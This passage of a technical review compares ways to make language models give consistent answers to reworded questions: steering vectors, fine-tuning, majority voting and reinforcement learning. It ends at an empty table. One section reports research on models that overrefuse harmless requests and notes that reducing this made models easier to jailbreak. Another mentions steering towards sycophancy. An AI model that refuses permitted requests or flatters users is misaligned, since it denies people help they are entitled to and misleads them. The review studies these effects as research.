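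Yang and colleagues also applied SCS to the fine-tuned model. On RobustSST2, accuracy rose from 91.39% to 91.51% and the standard deviation fell from 1.94 to 1.91. On RobustBOOLQ, accuracy stayed at 81.80% and the standard deviation fell from 3.87 to 3.63. They take this as a sign that SCS and fine-tuning can complement each other, but with six instructions and at most 1,000 test cases, changes this small are indistinguishable from noise.

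SCS took 0.10 to 0.14 GPU hours per task, compared with 1.68 to 2.80 for fine-tuning, which makes it 12 to 23 times faster. This saves less than three GPU hours per task, which would matter to someone who steers a model for hundreds of tasks, but hardly to someone who has a single task and needs the best result.

LF-Steering has only part of this advantage. Training its autoencoder took 32,000 steps on eight GPUs. Tasks that use the same layer can share the autoencoder, but a task for which another layer scores best would need a new autoencoder. LF-Steering also adds more computation while the model runs. SCS adds a few short vectors, which takes almost no computation, while LF-Steering computes 65,536 features using a matrix of about 268 million weights, roughly 4% of the size of the model.

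### Side effects on other tasks

A vector that makes a model consistent on one task might make it worse at others. To check this, Yang and colleagues applied the SCS vectors from RobustMRPC and tested the model on 500 items from each of four unrelated datasets. Two tested classification, scored by accuracy, and two tested news summarization, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The LF-Steering study extended the comparison to the other steering methods.

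| Method | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (IMDB) | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 88.6 | 21.36 | 14.28 |
| ActAdd | 67.2 | 89.6 | 21.31 | 14.43 |
| CAA | 69.0 | 89.0 | 21.35 | 14.44 |
| SCS | 70.2 | 89.4 | 21.14 | 14.45 |
| LF-Steering | 70.6 | 89.6 | 21.00 | 14.90 |

The differences are small. With 500 items, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about two points, so ActAdd's drop on news topics is the only change in accuracy large enough to distinguish from sampling error. The table suggests that none of the methods seriously harms performance on ordinary tasks of this kind. Yang and colleagues conclude in the LF-Steering paper that their method interferes least with other tasks, but the table doesn't show that, because LF-Steering has the lowest score on CNN/Daily Mail.

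For SCS, the reassuring results on side effects apply to the vectors from RobustMRPC, a dataset on which SCS changed accuracy by only 1.5 points. Vectors from RobustBOOLQ changed the model's answers much more, so they might also have larger side effects. The tests measured only how well the model did each task and used no paraphrased prompts, so they can't show whether greater consistency on one task carries over to another.

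## Does steering hold up on other models, tasks and wordings?

A search of research preprints in October 2026 found no replication of SCS or LF-Steering on a newer model, and no direct successor to either. One may exist outside those preprints, but the evidence that steering can make answers more consistent still seems to come from a single model from 2023. Other research on steering provides only indirect evidence about whether those results would carry over to other models.

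The nearest newer experiment on reworded prompts comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They gave eleven models of at most 4 billion parameters the same questions in 12 prompt templates, and related the change in an answer's log-probability to the change in the model's activations:

|log P(answer | q) − log P(answer | q′)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h(q) − h(q′)‖

The inequality holds approximately when the two wordings have similar activations. Here g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in h. When Liu and Chu forced the difference h(q) − h(q′) to zero at one layer, the model's output became less sensitive to the template.

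They call this activation steering, but the method replaces one wording's activations with the other's, as in patching. It needs both wordings, and a user who asks a question once supplies only one. By contrast, adding the same fixed vector to both wordings' activations doesn't change the difference between them at that layer.

### Opposite effects on different examples

A steering vector can work on average and still push some answers the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why, using contrastive activation addition (CAA) on 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which both consistency studies also used. Earlier work had found that CAA steered it well on some of these datasets and poorly on others, and that on individual questions it sometimes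 had almost no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

Braun found two properties of the activations that predict how reliably a steering vector works. One is whether the differences between paired training activations point in a similar direction. CAA averages these differences d(i) to get the vector v, and the cosine similarity between each d(i) and v measures how closely they align. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another gives (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both average to (1, 0), so the steering vector is the same. But the cosine similarity is 0.995 for the first behaviour and only 0.45 for the second, where the vector misses most of what distinguishes each pair.

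The other predictor is how well the vector separates examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. If the two groups average 3 and 1 along the vector's direction, they overlap little when the typical spread within each group is 0.5, but heavily when it is 3. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Nobody seems to have measured either property for consistency, and there is reason to expect problems with both. In SCS, the same prompt can appear in both groups with the same activations, so no direction can fully separate the groups. LF-Steering takes the absolute value of each feature's difference, which discards the sign needed to tell whether the examples agree. Both studies report averages across questions, so they don't show how many answers steering made less consistent.

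However, a behaviour that one method fails to steer may still be steerable with another. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports that seemingly unsteerable concepts can become completely steerable after subtle changes to how features are extracted. Choosing tokens and layers more carefully nearly doubled the number of concepts successfully steered in a benchmark of 512, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. This makes it plausible that consistency steering could work on much larger models, but also that it would need a new method for each one.

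### Does a vector still work when the prompt is reworded?

Steering would be of little use for consistency if the vector worked only with the prompt wording used to compute it, but the evidence is fairly encouraging. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) computed vectors with one instruction template and tested them with others, including paraphrases by GPT-4.5. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, steering remained about as effective overall, although the best steering strength varied.

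Braun compared steering vectors from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour being steered than on the phrasing of the training prompts.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found a somewhat larger effect of wording. Its experiments changed what a model did by transferring activations from one prompt to another. This mostly worked even when the two prompts described the task in different words, but less often than when the descriptions matched. Averaging the activations over four phrasings appeared to help, perhaps because it removed details of any one phrasing. SCS already averages over 24 instructions, and its test used six others, so transfer to new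 wordings probably isn't its main weakness.

But a steering vector can work equally well under every wording without narrowing the gap between two paraphrases' margins, so this robustness alone doesn't make the answers agree.

### When the answer letters change

Researchers often build a steering vector from multiple-choice questions and test it on more questions in the same format. If the vector was meant to favour the answer "expected", and "expected" was always option C, the model could score higher either because it now prefers that meaning or just because it prefers the letter C.

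Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separate the two with a test called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. They build a vector once, freeze it, and then reassign the letters. The task in their main dataset, NormBank, is to judge whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef.

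Suppose the vector is built to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", with A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. In the test, the letters mean something else, and steering changes their log-probabilities as follows:

| Letter | Meaning when building the vector | Meaning in the test | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | taboo | expected | 0 |
| B | normal | taboo | +0.3 |
| C | expected | normal | +3.0 |

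With the new letters, the effect on meaning is the change for "expected" minus the change for "taboo", which is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The effect on the old letters is the change for C minus the change for A, which is 3.0 − 0 = 3.0. The vector still pushes the model strongly towards C, although C now means "normal", and it slightly raises "taboo" relative to "expected".

These invented numbers are close to the real averages for that assignment. Gao and colleagues tested CAA on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length:

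| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. With the original letters, the vector appears to control the model's judgement very well. After the letters are reassigned, the shift towards the old letter is larger than the shift towards the meaning in all five cases, and the shift towards the meaning disappears or reverses in three of them.

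In these tests each letter stayed in its own row, so the model could have been following the row instead. Gao and colleagues therefore combined all six assignments of meanings with all six row orders and three sets of labels: A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3. They treated Z and 3 as the counterparts of C. Averaged over the combinations that each model could decode, the shifts were:

| Model | Intended meaning | Old letter or its counterpart | Old row |
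|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter, while the other three models followed the letter more. A result from one model, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, therefore doesn't reliably predict what steering does in another. The effect also weakened in every model when X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 replaced the original letters, so the vectors depended partly on those letters.

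Before steering, all four models answered only about half of the NormBank questions correctly, so their judgements may have been easy to override. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the 309 pairs of questions that a model answered correctly under all six assignments, the old letter still had the larger effect on average.

### Where the letter effect comes from

Where researchers extract the vector makes a large difference. Gao and colleagues normally took activations from the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed the options. When they took them from the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect, measured as a change in probability, fell from 0.218 to 0.004. The effect on meaning remained close to zero, so the vector still didn't work.

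Halfway through the network, the old letter had a smaller effect on average than the meaning, but from about five-eighths of the way onward it had a larger one. A part of the vector with 15.4% of its squared length carried 96.3% of the letter effect. This part lies in directions that directly change the model's preference between the letters.

Both consistency methods take activations at the last token of the prompt, and LF-Steering chooses its layer from a range mostly in the second half of the network. Under these conditions, Gao and colleagues found vectors that push towards particular answer tokens.

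The pattern was much the same in three models with a method like Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the attention heads whose probes are most accurate. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe classified 78.5% of validation examples correctly, but the selected intervention did not move answers in the intended direction even with the original letters. This failure shows that a head can contain information about an answer without being a useful place to change it, which is relevant to SCS because it also selects components by the accuracy of their probes.

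The letter effect varied by model and dataset. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, three models again followed the old letter and Qwen followed the meaning. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the meaning had the larger average effect under all five new assignments. But Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers on that dataset, so the difference may be due to the layer as much as the task.

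They also compared multiple-choice results with written answers, using published CAA vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between two letters but didn't increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector failed on multiple choice but raised the sycophancy of written answers by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. A consistency method could likewise work on "yes" and "no" but fail on longer answers, or the reverse.

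### Relabelling the answers in consistency tests

Steering may have improved the results on RobustBOOLQ only by pushing the model towards "yes". To help check this, researchers could keep the steering vector fixed and tell the model to reply "no" when the passage supports a yes and "yes" when it doesn't.

If 62.3% of the correct answers are yes, as in the original training questions, three extreme cases would give these accuracies:

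| What steering does | Usual key | Reversed key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model always write the word "yes" | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| Makes the model always conclude that the answer is yes | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Makes the model read every passage correctly | 100% | 100% |

Answers to paraphrases would agree perfectly in all three cases, so consistency alone can't distinguish them. Reversing the key exposes a push towards a particular word, but not one towards the meaning "yes". To detect that, researchers would need to score yes-questions and no-questions separately.

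Llama-2-7B-Chat might struggle with a reversed key without steering. When Gao and colleagues gave it two made-up codewords for two answers and asked which codeword stood for which answer, it was right only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers would have to check that the unsteered model can follow the reversed key before blaming the vector for a drop in accuracy.

### Do the same features stay active after a paraphrase?

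Methods that steer individual features have an additional problem if a paraphrase changes which features are active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether this happens in what they call interpretable replacement networks. These include sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders use a similar list of features to imitate an MLP's output. The underlying models were small, from GPT-2 to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

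They reworded sentences at three levels. A minor change replaced one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. A medium change replaced all the content words before the target, and for a major change a language model rephrased the sentence. At each layer, they compared the 20 most active features before and after with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share k features, the index is

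J = k / (40 − k)

so identical lists score 1 and lists with ten features in common score 0.33. These are the results for the sparse autoencoders:

| Model | Minor, worst layer | Minor, average layer | Major, worst layer | Major, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
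| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% for minor changes and 95% for major ones. Both figures match the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, which is the least stable in the table. In that layer, a major change left only about two of the top 20 features in common. Even in Gemma 2's worst layer, about ten remained after a major change and about fifteen after a minor one.

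Ladner and Althoff describe their paraphrases as adversarial, so ordinary ones may have a smaller effect. Some of their paraphrases probably also changed the meaning, since a WordNet synonym may fit only one sense of a word. In their opening example, a synonym changes the dominant features from a "pathogen" sense of culture to a "workplace" sense. The autoencoder also doesn't cause every change in features. The underlying model changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases, so in those cases its features should perhaps change too.

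Even with those reservations, the result is a problem for any method that selects features by comparing two wordings. If rewording changes many features anyway, most of the differences between a correctly answered prompt and its wrongly answered paraphrase may be unrelated to the error. LF-Steering selects features because they differ between such prompts. It also boosts only active features, so two paraphrases can get different boosts.

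It's unclear how serious this is for LF-Steering, because its autoencoder keeps 192 features active instead of 20, and Ladner and Althoff didn't test Llama-2-7B. One could check directly by measuring how many of the features LF-Steering selects are active under every wording of a question, separately for questions the model answers consistently and those it answers inconsistently.

Better autoencoders may help only partly. Ladner and Althoff retrained one for GPT-2 to stay accurate under small changes to its input, which reduced the proven upper bound on its error by about 90%. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 under such changes.

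### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

The side-effect tests in the two consistency studies covered unrelated tasks such as classifying news and summarising articles. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) argue that researchers should also test abilities closely related to the one they steer, and repeat those tests under difficult conditions. They tested five steering methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

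One aim was to reduce overrefusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. Steering reduced these refusals, and the models largely continued to refuse harmful requests. But they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This happened even when the researchers trained the steering method to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

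Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models did so more often and still answered well when the prompt contained no such information. However, they also became more susceptible to irrelevant or misleading text in the prompt.

A model steered to be consistent should still change its answer when the question really changes. If it gives the same answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is there a collapsed lung?", it should still be able to give a different answer for another patient. It should also distinguish the capital of the Netherlands from its seat of government. Neither consistency study tested this ability. A vector that makes the model less responsive to its input could damage it while still scoring well on paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan's image-swapping test on MedGemma-4B is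 one suitable check.

Strong steering can also damage the text in ways that a test recording only "yes" or "no" would miss. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian) found that steering vectors could control properties such as topic and sentiment in summaries, but that high strengths consistently led to repetition and invented facts.

### The same facts in different languages

The closest positive evidence from a newer model involves translated questions rather than paraphrased ones. A model can answer the same question differently in different languages, especially when more than one answer is valid, as with the nationality of someone who holds two citizenships. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make the answers that Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, gives to English questions resemble its answers in German,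 Spanish or Bulgarian.

For each fact, Manev sampled ten answers at each of two levels of randomness, varying the prompt template. Where the answers differed between languages, Manev paired an answer the model gave in English with one it gave in the other language, then used CAA to build vectors from these pairs that steer the model from the first answer towards the second. Manev searched all 48 layers and 15 strengths to choose where and how strongly to steer.

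The table gives the distance between the English answers and those in the other language on facts held out for testing. A distance of 0 means identical distributions of answers, and 1 means no answers in common. These results come from the most reliable method of pairing answers.

| Language | No change | Steering | Persona prompt | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.490 | 0.501 |
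| German | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.411 | 0.462 |

Steering reduced the distance between answers to equivalent questions by 14% for Bulgarian, 17% for German and 6% for Spanish, although the Spanish result wasn't statistically significant. Across the three languages and three ways of pairing the answers, it reduced the distance in eight of nine cases. A fixed vector can therefore bring a newer model's answers closer together, but most of the difference remained.

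The persona prompt, which only told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country in question, did better than steering in all three rows. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that such gaps may arise because a prompt strongly affects the activations at some tokens and hardly changes others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. When they trained a steering method to reproduce it, the method outperformed existing ones and compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

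Steering also caused more damage than the alternatives on ordinary facts that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved the English answers further from the Bulgarian ones for 182 facts and closer for 36. For Spanish, the figures were 234 and 58. If the same happened with paraphrases, a vector that made some answers consistent could disrupt many more that were already consistent, and a test set of mostly difficult questions would not show this.

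The effect didn't extend to other kinds of questions either. Manev tested this on 150 everyday scenarios in English, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated and Manev reviewed and refined. Each offered one option typical of English-speaking countries and one typical of the other country, such as dinner at 6:30 PM or, for Spain, 9:30 PM. The model chose the other country's option 32.7% of the time without steering, 33.3% with steering and 86.0% with the persona prompt.

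## Do training and voting make answers more consistent than steering does?

Training can directly target the difference between two wordings, which a fixed steering vector doesn't do. Voting leaves the model unchanged and combines its answers to several wordings.

### A loss that compares two wordings

Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same X-ray. They measured the gap between the two answers with the symmetric KL divergence:

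consistency loss = ½ [KL(P, P′) + KL(P′, P)], where KL(P, P′) = Σ P(a) log[P(a)/P′(a)]

Here P and P′ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" under the two wordings. With only two answers, this simplifies to

consistency loss = ½ (p − p′)(m − m′)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of "yes" and m and m′ are the margins. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, the margins are 2.20 and 0.41 and the loss is ½ × 0.3 × 1.79 = 0.27. Training therefore pushes the two margins together.

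The second part of the loss rewards the correct answer under both wordings:

accuracy loss = −log P(correct) − log P′(correct)

An example with two X-rays, one showing fluid around the lungs and one without, illustrates why training needs both parts. For each X-ray, a model is asked whether there is fluid, in two different wordings. The table adds up the losses for three possible models.

| Model | Consistency loss | Accuracy loss | Total |
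|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "yes" 90% and 60% on the X-ray with fluid, 10% and 40% on the other | 0.54 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| Gives "yes" 99% every time | 0 | 9.23 | 9.23 |
| Gives the correct answer 99% every time | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The consistency loss is zero for both the last two models, so it can't favour the correct one. Always answering "yes" is also easier to learn, because it doesn't require looking at the X-ray.

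When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B with the consistency loss alone, it learned to answer "yes" to every question after one pass through the training data. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of test questions for which "yes" was correct.

They then gave the two losses equal weight and trained LoRA adapters in layers 15 to 19 on 500 pairs from the Boston hospital. The adapters added about 0.1% to the model's weights. They tested the model on 158 other questions from that hospital and 250 from PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection not used in training.

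| Test questions | Flip rate | Average difference in margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, before training | 14.6% | 1.63 | 84.2% |
| Boston, after training | 4.4% | 0.33 | 82.3% |
| PadChest, before training | 13.6% | 1.08 | 66.4% |
| PadChest, after training | 7.8% | 0.35 | 69.4% |

On the Boston questions, flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers fell from 133 to 130. The trained model answered "yes" 76 times and "no" 82 times, so it hadn't become consistent by giving the same answer to every question.

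Lower confidence alone can't explain the smaller differences in margin, because shrinking every margin equally wouldn't have prevented any flips.

On PadChest, the flip rate fell by 43%, which means much of the benefit carried over to another hospital. Accuracy there rose by three points, which is about one standard error and could be chance. Neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 is a whole number, so these figures may be averages over several runs.

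Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried adapters in other layers. On a separate set of 355 validation questions, every choice of layers eliminated the flips, but the average difference in margin varied:

| Layers with adapters | Average difference in margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 9 (chosen at random) | 0.30 |
| All | 0.34 |
| 15 to 19 (chosen because of Feature 3818) | 0.38 |
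| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

Five layers chosen at random did better than the five chosen because of Feature 3818. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest, but didn't test, that adapters in early layers prevent the sensitivity from developing, whereas those in later layers have to correct it.

They also don't report a run with the accuracy loss alone. Since that loss trains the model to give the correct answer under both wordings, it might have prevented many of the flips by itself.

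### What voting can and can't do

Voting works even with a model available only through a company's website. A program rewords the question, collects the model's answer to each version and returns the most common answer.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in five wordings and gets each wording right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least three of the five answers are right is

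10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If a model answers each of five wordings correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, majority voting raises accuracy to 68%. But if the errors coincide, the model gets all five wordings right on 60% of questions and all five wrong on the rest, so every vote is unanimous and accuracy stays at 60%.

Voting can make a model less accurate. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of wordings correctly on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones, for an average of 60%. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over five wordings is right on 99% of the easy questions but only 16% of the hard ones, which lowers overall accuracy to 58%.

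Faghih and colleagues found that majority voting scored 2 to 5 points higher than the average paraphrase for all 13 models on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts and where most answers were wrong or missing, voting beat the average only for GPT-4.1 and did slightly worse for 11 of the others.

Voting looks less useful when compared with the benchmark's original wording. On GSM8K, it was more accurate only for GPT-3.5. But a user's question is usually more like the paraphrases than like a carefully edited benchmark item, so the average paraphrase is probably the fairer comparison. Some of the gain over that average may come from outvoting the answers to faulty paraphrases.

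A voting program would produce faulty paraphrases too. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) shows how much they can lower accuracy. When Llama-3.1-70B reworded questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, it turned a question about someone's nationality into one about their ethnic background. A smaller Llama model got 37.0% of the original questions exactly right but only 27.4% of the reworded ones. When the researchers showed the paraphrasing model the correct answer and told it to keep that answer valid, the score on the reworded questions was 36.4%. A voting program can't do this because it doesn't know the correct answer.

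Faghih and colleagues measured how accurate the votes were, not whether two users would get the same answer. In the 60% example with independent errors, two single answers would agree 52% of the time. If each user's answer came from a separate vote over five new wordings, the two answers would agree 57% of the time, rising to 74% with 25 wordings per vote.

Voting takes more computation as the number of wordings grows. In the test by Faghih and colleagues, each vote on a GSM8K question required more than nine answers on average, not counting the model calls to write and check the paraphrases.

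### Training a model on its own votes

Flip-Flop Consistency, the method of Hejabi and colleagues, holds the vote during training, so the finished model needs only one answer per question. It doesn't need correct answers either. For each training question:

1. The model answers under every available prompt template. If no answer gets more than half of the votes, the method skips the question.
2. The majority answer becomes the label, and training raises its probability under every template.
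3. The method picks the templates that gave the majority answer with the largest margins. It pulls the probabilities under the other templates towards the average of this confident group.
4. It also pulls the members of the confident group towards each other.

For example, suppose three templates give "yes" with margins of 3, 2 and 0.4, and two give "no". The label is "yes". If the confident group holds two templates, they are the ones with margins of 3 and 2, and training pulls the low-margin "yes" and both "no" answers towards theirs.

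Hejabi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on each of 11 classification datasets, with 4 to 15 templates per dataset. Average pairwise agreement rose from 66.9% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 60.1% to 74.3% for Llama-3.2-3B. F1, an accuracy-like score that drops when a model neglects one of the possible answers, rose by about 9 points for Qwen and 8 for Llama.

Most of the improvement came from the vote. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen only on the majority labels and left out steps 3 and 4, agreement rose by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, compared with 11.6 and 8.9 for the full method. They also tried an older method, swarm distillation, which brings the probabilities under different templates closer together without first finding a majority. It lowered agreement by 0.4 points on average, which suggests that training for agreement works much better when the majority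 answer is found first.

However, the majority answer can be wrong. On the hardest part of ANLI, where the model decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, Qwen's agreement rose from 52.8% to 68.7%. Its F1 rose only from 31.0 to 35.8, about what guessing among three answers would get. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the untrained model's agreement was already 85.0%, but its F1 was only 11.5. It was probably giving nearly the same answer to every question. Training raised agreement to 87.0% and lowered F1 to 10.0.

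The gains carried over to other tasks. Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other ten. Agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average gain was 7.5 points. Neither study of steering for consistency included a test like this. Hejabi and colleagues also held back some templates for four datasets, and the trained model generally became more consistent on those too.

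Other methods match activations instead of answers. According to Hejabi and colleagues, Yan and co-authors trained a model in 2024 to give paraphrased instructions similar hidden states, and to give the same instruction different hidden states when its inputs differed. The second goal probably has the same role as the accuracy loss in MedGemma-4B, which is to keep the model from meeting the first goal by giving every prompt identical activations. The method raised accuracy on unseen rewordings by an average of 2.5% over ordinary instruction tuning.

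Training a model to give matching answers may also bring its activations closer together. After Flip-Flop training, the activations just before the answer were more similar across templates on 10 of the 11 datasets, although the average cosine similarity rose by only 0.04. In the four datasets where Hejabi and colleagues checked, activations for questions with different correct answers stayed at least as far apart as before, so training hadn't just made all the activations more alike.

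### When a system also looks up documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. Rewording a question can then change the answer because the search finds different documents or because the model responds differently to the same ones.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* separates the two by giving the model the same five documents for every paraphrase. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning. In each training step, the model answers six paraphrases of a question four times each, with random sampling. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

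r(i,j) = average of s(a(i,j), a(u,k)) over all u ≠ i and all k

where a(i,j) is the j-th answer to paraphrase i and s measures the overlap in words. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that paraphrase.

Suppose the model gives two answers to one wording, "Canberra" and "Sydney". If three of the four answers to the other wordings are "Canberra" and one is "Sydney", the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so training makes "Canberra" more likely. If most of the other answers were "Sydney", training would reinforce that instead. For questions with short answers, the study therefore adds a reward for matching the correct answer. For questions with long answers, it rewards only agreement and penalizes moving too far from the original model.

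The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model judged how often two answers agreed. Accuracy is the share of short answers that contain the correct answer, or the share of long answers that a judge model accepted.

| Dataset | Consistency before training | Before training, same documents | After training | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 74% → 83% |
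| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 42% → 48% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 37% → 40% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 12% → 25% |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 62.8% | 74.2% | 72.7% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 53.2% | 68.2% | 59.3% | 61% → 59% |

Before training, using the same documents for every wording of a question removed 25% of the inconsistency on HotpotQA and 48% on TriviaQA, with the other datasets in between. At least half of the inconsistency therefore remained on every dataset.

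Retrieval affects consistency most when paraphrases find different documents. For 31% of the questions in Natural Questions, less than a fifth of the documents overlapped. Using the same documents for the paraphrases raised consistency on these questions from 41.5% to 67.0%. Where at least half the documents overlapped, doing so changed consistency by only 4.3 points.

Training worked better with correct answers. On the four datasets with short answers, the trained model was more consistent when given different documents than the untrained model was when given identical ones. It didn't reach that level on either dataset with long answers. Almost all the accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per dataset, so the four-point gain on ELI5 could easily be due to chance.

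An experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA supplies the comparison missing from the MedGemma study:

| Reward | Consistency | Exact match with the correct answer | Contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Correctness only | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Agreement only | 79.0% | 51.5% | 59.0% |
| Both | 81.8% | 60.0% | 68.0% |

Rewarding correctness alone barely improved consistency, so the agreement reward did help. Training on agreement alone also didn't make the model collapse into giving every question the same answer. This may be because reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model has produced it, and a model is much less likely to repeat one answer across trivia questions than across yes-or-no questions.

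The study cites the rise in exact matches from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that training for agreement also improves accuracy. But the share of responses that contained the correct answer rose by only one percentage point, so most of the rise in exact matches probably came from the model learning to answer without extra words.

### Having the model reword the question first

Both self-paraphrasing and RoParQ's training have a model reword the question before it answers. For self-paraphrasing, Faghih and colleagues used only a prompt, which instructed the model to write several paraphrases, use them to understand what the user meant, and then give one final answer. Writing the paraphrases in a separate call made no meaningful difference, so a single call with a longer output is enough.

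They tested it on part of SimpleQA. The last column gives the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
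| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

With self-paraphrasing, six of the seven models gave more right answers, which Faghih and colleagues emphasise, but five of those six also gave many more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29. Only GPT-4.1 gave more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. The test used only one wording of each question, so it doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes answers more consistent.

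In RoParQ, Choi similarly trained models to restate a multiple-choice question, check that the same option is still correct and then answer. Choi used LoRA on 2,194 general-knowledge questions and 4,998 mathematics questions with known answers. The table converts the XParaCon scores back to the average standard deviation across the three wordings of a question, in percentage points (lower is better).

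| Model and subject | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
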